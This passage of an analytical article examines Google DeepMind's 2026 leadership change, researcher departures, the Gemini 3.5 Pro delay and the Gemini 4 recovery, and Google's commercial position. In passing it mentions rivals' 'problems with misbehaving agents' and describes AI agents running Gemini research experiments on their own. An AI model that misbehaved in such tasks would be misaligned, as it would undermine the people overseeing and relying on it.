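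Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was close and wanted time for "the big picture". Pichai also wrote that Google needed to improve in some areas and had to accelerate, but neither man attributed the new role to late models.

Two people whom Albergotti describes as familiar with Hassabis's thinking said the change had been at least a year in the making. Hassabis had been passing responsibility for Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Both said nobody had forced him out.

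Other evidence supports the gradual handover. Hassabis's message said Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", and one of the engineers Nolan interviewed had noticed reporting lines moving away from Hassabis. There is less evidence that he left the post entirely by choice. People close to an executive have an obvious reason to describe his exit as voluntary, and the flagship model was late.

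If Albergotti's report is right, Hassabis had spent most of the year before the June interview handing over daily management of Gemini, the model most people judged Google by. He was probably also discussing his own change of job. This may be why he answered a question about the race to AGI by citing the size and range of the research staff, and said so little about Gemini. Albergotti recalled in August that Hassabis had seemed uninterested in talking about Google's AI products.

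Hassabis may still have been sincere. AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), a Chinese account of the Cannes interview, reports that he doubted models trained only on text and code would lead to AGI. He could therefore have honestly regarded Google's video and world models as the real frontier. But he was still chief executive, so he presumably knew that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in trouble.

### Faster decisions or lost independence

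A Google executive told Albergotti that people inside the company expected the change to speed up AI development. Reuters interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development and concluded that the reorganisation was part of an effort to win the model race. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases and was good at handling Google's internal politics.

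The same changes reduced DeepMind's independence. At a staff meeting on 6 August, employees learned that some teams would move from DeepMind to other parts of Google, two people told Reuters. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to a failing project with a huge reorganisation that reallocates computing power and priorities. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) presents two competing explanations for Hassabis's move.

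Both interpretations can be right. Pichai can get faster decisions about Gemini if the person running it reports to him and has no separate company to protect. But this also makes it harder for the lab to refuse a commercial request or defend a project that has no product. Google says the lab has kept its research autonomy.

Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks after 30 September. It had previously gone more than seven months without releasing a large model. This fits the hope that the new structure would speed up decisions, but it can't have contributed much to Argon. Google had said before August that it was training Gemini 4, and Hassabis mentioned its progress in his message. Kavukcuoglu had also been running much of the work before his promotion. The change may have helped more with Carbon and Neon, which came later.

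Any harm from the loss of independence would take longer to appear, mainly in which scientists choose to join and in research unrelated to Gemini.

### Research staff under Kavukcuoglu

Kavukcuoglu gave two long interviews in late November, one to the Financial Times and one to Google DeepMind's own podcast. According to 王, Kavukcuoglu conceded that it matters when well-known researchers leave. He also said he still worked closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's attention had moved away from frontier language models.

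On the podcast he compared Google's research to a funnel. Many researchers explore new designs, training methods and kinds of data, and the ideas that pass testing go into Gemini. While one team builds the current version, others work on the next two. A large research staff is an advantage in exploring ideas, but fewer people decide which ones go into Gemini, and Noam Shazeer, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals had been among them.

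Kavukcuoglu credited much of the recent progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors. AI agents now control part of the computing power for Gemini research and run experiments on their own, though Google has not automated the whole process. He expects the agents' share of computing power to grow.

Google's published example is AlphaEvolve, which writes computer programs, tests them and improves the best ones. It found a way to schedule work that frees up about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also sped up one of Gemini's calculations, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but too small to explain how Gemini caught up. Any larger contribution from agents would have to come from the experiments that Google has not described.

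Agents could help recruitment by making the lab a more productive place to work, since they can test ideas that researchers would never have had time to try. But they could also hurt recruitment, because they use chips that researchers want for their own experiments.

The podcast's presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked whether AI could make a leap like the one from older language networks to the Transformer. Kavukcuoglu thought it possible but had not seen it happen, so even by his account the agents cannot yet do the kind of work that made Shazeer famous.

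Barret Zoph is still Google's most prominent research recruit since the reorganisation. He announced his return three weeks afterwards.

### Did departures delay Gemini, or did delays cause departures?

The June departures probably did not cause Google's trouble with coding, which appears to have begun earlier. One of Nolan's engineers dates the neglect of coding to the summer of 2025, when Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals were all leading Gemini. All three were still there in May 2026, when Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro within weeks.

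Shazeer announced he was leaving on 17 June, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished. His departure could have slowed later attempts to fix the model, which might help explain why Google missed the July date and abandoned the model. But it can't explain why the model was weak at coding in the first place.

It is more plausible that delays encouraged people to leave. Senior researchers would have known about disappointing test results long before customers did, and employees cited frustration at being behind as one reason for the exits. This explanation fits Jonas Adler, who worked on coding, better than Jumper, whose main interest was science. Neither man has publicly confirmed it.

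If Adler left partly because Google was behind in coding, Google lost someone who might have helped it catch up. Earlier exits may also have contributed to the lag, since Zeki traced the fall in DeepMind's ratio of hires to exits back to 2023. Testing this would require dated figures for coding specialists, which neither Zeki nor Google has published.

Google fell behind while Shazeer was there and took first place in the autumn, four months after he left. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals probably still deserve some of the credit for Gemini 4, because they were at Google for most of the research behind it. Kavukcuoglu said that each generation of Gemini draws on at least a year of research, and that his team had chosen the directions now producing results six or seven months earlier, in about April or May. The recovery therefore doesn't clearly show that Google could manage without its stars.

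The same delay suggests roughly when a fairer test will be possible. Models that depend on research directions chosen after Shazeer left should start to appear around the turn of the year, and models with a full year of that research behind them should appear in summer 2027. For Dean and Vinyals, the dates are about seven weeks later. If Gemini is still competitive then, Google will have much better evidence that it can replace its leading researchers.

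### What else could explain the models' standing

Anthropic's early focus on coding is an important part of the explanation. Computers can check whether a program passes its tests, which gives a lab plenty of reliable feedback for training. A model that codes well also helps the lab's researchers work faster. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's internal codebase, according to DeepTech. Early progress made later progress easier for Google's rivals, so Google may have lost more than a year's attention to coding.

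Caution about safety is a weaker explanation. Google gave Argon to cybersecurity partners first and took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release. Mills suggested that people might judge Google's extra time less harshly after rivals' problems with misbehaving agents. But Google made Argon generally available only 13 days after announcing it, and reports attribute Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay to its coding.

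Google's priorities explain the pattern better than a shortage of talent does. The lab fell behind mainly in the area its staff said it had neglected, and improved fastest there once managers focused on it. A general shortage of good researchers should have affected more areas, and would be hard to reconcile with first place in both November 2025 and October 2026. Talent could still matter, because choosing priorities depends on senior researchers' judgement. If so, the people who later left share some responsibility for neglecting that area.

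### Doing well without the best model

Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI even if its models were not the best, because it also has chips, a cloud business and popular products. He said winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Albergotti thought Google was probably in the best position to win the consumer market because of its TPUs, its existing users and Android.

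Good evidence supports this. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August, when Google's models were at their weakest relative to rivals. Cloud revenue was also growing fast.

Developers, who can switch more easily, behaved differently. In July, none of Google's models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. After Neon came out, daily use of Antigravity and the Gemini app reached record highs. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that people move quickly to better products, but declined to give user numbers. It seems that distribution protected Google from the worst effects of a weak model, but that quality still mattered.

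Google's chips may also let it charge less. Neon cost $6.86 per task in Artificial Analysis' coding test, compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Carbon at its standard price cost about a quarter more per task than GPT-6 Astra on the general index. Low prices can mean low profit margins. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026, and in the second quarter its free cash flow, the money left after investment, turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

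The argument is a strong defence of Alphabet's business, but like Morningstar's case for the shares, it has little bearing on what Hassabis said about researchers. Google also aims higher than this. Kavukcuoglu calls staying at the frontier "Priority Zero" and still wants Google to be the first to build AGI.
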